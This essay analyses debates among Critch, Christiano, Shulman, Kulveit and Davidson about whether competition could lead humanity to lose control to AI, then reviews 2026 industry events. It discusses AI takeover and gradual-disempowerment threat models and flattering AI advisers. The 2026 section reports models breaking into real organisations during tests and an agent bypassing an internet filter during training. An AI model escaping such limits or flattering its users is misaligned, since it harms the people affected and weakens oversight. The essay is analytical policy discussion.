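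Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and warned against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1. If you multiply 0.9999 by itself a million times, the result is practically zero. He described how a board of directors might let alignment fall. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. Even if it warns the directors that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody arranges a deal, and Critch hinted that antitrust law could get in the way of one.

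According to Christiano, a chief executive is clearly misaligned if it keeps the directors satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. A well-aligned one would explain the danger to them and help them look for a way out.

Another commenter suspected that the two men were picturing different kinds of meeting. If a small team can check the system in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why the board gives up the checks. If a check takes a significant share of the human effort that went into training the system, most of the problem lies in the system. Companies could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording how long their checks take and how much business the checks lose them.

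### A few powerful states

Shulman objected that a handful of governments could force a slowdown because they account for so much of the world economy. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These governments could take large losses from a slowdown and still be ahead of everyone else. They already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

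If each of these governments had AI advisers honest enough not to hide an approaching extinction, its leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought they would treat this danger as they have treated nuclear war rather than climate change, because they wouldn't need to care about strangers or future generations to want to survive. The advisers would also help officials stop any domestic AI company whose products threatened to overthrow the government.

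He allowed for exceptions. AI might let small firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. The United States and China might also knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch asked Shulman for a probability. Critch's own estimate was at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity unintentionally dies out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. He wrote that both figures had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments had begun to put pressure on the industry. Shulman gave no figure for a race to the bottom, but he thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of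 the risk.

Another commenter described a war that honest AI advisers fail to prevent. The leaders of two countries see their AI systems outperform people in many fields, and assume that the systems must also be good at military bargaining. The systems aren't, but they sincerely recommend threats that take effect automatically. A crisis triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems so bad at forecasting. The commenter answered that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

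This exchange shows that Shulman's argument requires advisers who are both honest and good at predicting what will happen when they bargain with one another. The leaders also have to know whether their advisers can predict this well.

### How fast would generous owners fall behind?

Critch feared that companies and groups whose only aim was to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also cared about other things, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In Christiano's example, owners on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner saves 95% and spends the rest on improving people's lives. By the time the world economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it has fallen by about half.

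The loss is smaller than that if each owner's growth rate is proportional to the share of income saved. When the whole economy grows by a factor of $G$, the generous owner's wealth grows by $G^{0.95/0.99}$. The fraction of the original share that remains is therefore

$$G^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} = 10{,}000^{-0.0404} \approx 0.69$$

So the owner keeps 69% of the original share. Christiano's figure is closer to the result under a different assumption, where the owner keeps 95% of all their wealth each time the economy doubles, others keep 99%, and about 58% of the share remains. Under the first assumption, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{49}$ before the owner's share fell to 1% of the original.

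The result depends heavily on how much the owner spends:

| Share of income the owner saves | What remains of the owner's share after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano expected the spending to be a small part of income, because keeping people safe and comfortable would cost little in an economy thousands of times richer than ours. He added that taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. If competition did cause a catastrophe, he expected it to come through insecure property rights, a race to claim space, or a war between blocs that saved at different rates, and the obvious remedy would then be a treaty.

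Critch agreed that these were dangers, and that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run. He disagreed about the early years, when companies and states would be automating fastest and anyone who ignored human values might gain a lot. If a careful country grows 5% a year and a reckless one grows 15%, the reckless country gains on the careful one by a factor of about 2.5 in ten years. By comparison, the generous owner's rivals gain on that owner by a factor of less than 1.5 over the 10,000-fold expansion. Neither Christiano nor Critch had evidence about how large the early advantage would be.

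### A way of doing business that spreads

Critch explained how a small advantage could grow by imagining two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, some businesses begin to put efficiency above everything else. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. But A becomes more productive and starts to threaten B, and by then A's leaders have little power to restrain the businesses responsible. B has to keep up, so it lets similar businesses take over at home.

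Christiano asked why the efficient businesses had pulled ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest just as hard and spend the proceeds later. Critch replied that anyone who wants influence will often find it easiest to copy the efficient businesses or invest in them, which makes such businesses more common. He also cited the writer Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. If so, businesses that all aimed to maximise production might cooperate across borders more easily than the societies around them.

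Christiano doubted this and asked for an example. An American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would make less money, so selection would work against it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But any two companies could make that deal, whatever their values, so the example doesn't show that uniform values give an advantage.

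Critch's argument about copying is stronger. Christiano accepted that the efficient businesses would have an advantage once copying them was the best strategy, and Japan's response to Commodore Perry is an example of a country adopting a rival's methods under threat. Critch still needs to explain how the first businesses get ahead. The automated chief executive could be the explanation, if companies that stop checking their AI systems move much faster than companies that don't.

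The dispute affected what Critch and Christiano thought new researchers should work on. Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment research anyway, so he wanted newcomers to study how companies and states that use AI could bargain with each other. Christiano thought alignment research was the easiest way to reduce the disadvantage of keeping human values. Shulman thought aligned systems, once clever enough, could do the technical research on cooperation themselves, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

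### Would the people in charge lose power too?

The same disagreement arose after Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence once nobody needs their work, but doubts that everyone would. He guesses that if people solve the technical problem of alignment, the chance that all humans lose power anyway is ten times lower than the chance of an extreme concentration of power among humans, or of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

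His economic argument is that somebody will own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems earn wages, people can make more of them so easily that competition will push their wages down towards their running costs, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax whatever was left.

Davidson's political argument is close to Shulman's. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks perhaps dozens of people control them. These people would have truthful AI advisers, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement. Davidson can't see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would end up powerless. He also expects people to understand the problem better as it develops, and to respond then.

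In reply to Davidson's notes, Kulveit argued that people can keep formal control after losing real control. British customs officers have collected money in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has almost no say over them. People who live on investments would also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. One of Kulveit's co-authors explained that this dependence matters more when there are no wages, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

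Kulveit also rejects the idea that dozens of people control the largest states and companies. He thinks the nominal leader is often more like a servant of the organisation, which fits List and Pettit's claim that institutions can have goals of their own. If a government's AI systems serve the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead obey the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

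Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. Another commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power hadn't been too subtle to notice. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully, with those examples in mind. If AI followed the same course, it would first take some countries by force, which is closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. This is a good objection to Kulveit's analogy, but it doesn't help Davidson much, because Charles and James knew they were losing power and still couldn't stop it.

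They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expected people with money to pay for books, films and AI companions that did them good, and expected others to copy the people who flourished. Kulveit answered that culture determines much of what people want to buy. He claimed that anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money, influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson pointed out that Musk has remained exceptionally productive, and that an idea that left its believers unable to function would spread less well. That limits how much popular ideas can harm the people who hold them, but an idea can harm everyone else without making its believers less productive.

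### When nobody wants the warning

Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, so hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop the process. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they are imperfectly aligned and divert more and more resources to purposes that no human values. People who profit from these systems adopt beliefs that justify using them, for example that an AI system's aims are as good as ours, or that nothing twenty years away matters. They prefer systems that flatter them, and companies gradually stop selling the ones that give unwelcome warnings. People have no strong selfish reason to stop, because none of them expects to die.

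Rival states might also be unable to verify each other's promises. To check that another country's AI will keep an agreement, an inspecting system would need to see that AI's code and training data. But the other country won't show them to a system that it hasn't itself verified.

Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He thinks AI systems will have to be truthful wherever users can check their answers, and that this truthfulness may carry over to questions users can't check. In the version with imperfect alignment, people could also have millions of AI researchers work on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. He admits this might not be enough if alignment becomes harder as systems become more capable.

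One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why leaders today so often choose bad advisers when good advice is available. Davidson answered that advisers might fail to warn people adequately about a future much worse than it could have been, but would be less likely to fail if everyone was going to die. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger for extinction than for a slow loss of influence that leaves everyone comfortable.

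Leaders might also fully understand the danger and accept it. Another of the paper's authors imagined someone deciding to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over. If enough people made that choice, others might have to follow to keep up. Even people who wanted to cooperate would need to agree on how to divide the gains. If two states could gain a total of 10 by slowing down, but each insists on at least 6, they get nothing, however well informed they are.

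### The AI companies in 2026

Shulman expected the important coordination problems to arise among the people developing AI, and events in 2026 give some evidence about how they behave. A few companies led the field, and their chief executives talked openly about catastrophe while competing for customers.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critch's account of the boards, applied to AI companies, would have predicted this. Anthropic's leaders knew why they had made the promise, but keeping it unilaterally had become too great a competitive disadvantage.

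The summer fits that account less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its September post *Path to Astra* reports that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

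These pauses required little sacrifice, though. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A company can give up that much without falling far behind, like an owner who saves 95% while others save 99%. The pauses are therefore little evidence of what a company would do if caution meant losing half its business.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match that commitment, and that Musk had posted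 "Dario is right".

Well-informed leaders were now agreeing in public, as Shulman and Davidson would have hoped. But they had committed to evaluators, who don't slow anyone down on their own. Ten days later Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's September article *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The evaluators could still be useful if the companies ever agree to slow down, because rivals are more likely to keep an agreement when they can quickly find out who has broken it.

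On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and paused other work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Google announced a new flagship model two days after that news broke.

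Of the year's decisions, OpenAI's choice to shelve the model is the strongest evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. It doesn't prove that the company's leaders acted because of their own goals, since an AI system that breaks into other people's computers can also bring lawsuits and investigations. The Reuters report *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* confirmed at the end of September that American regulators were already investigating the industry. A different chief executive facing the same incidents and regulators might also have shelved the model. OpenAI also acted alone and after its systems had misbehaved, whereas Shulman and Davidson described leaders who foresee a disaster and bargain to prevent it.

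Governments, on which Shulman had mainly relied, did less. On 25 September the United States announced that it would set up a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

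By early October neither government had agreed to slow anything down. But Shulman's prediction was about leaders whose own superintelligent advisers tell them they are about to die, and no leader in 2026 had such an adviser.
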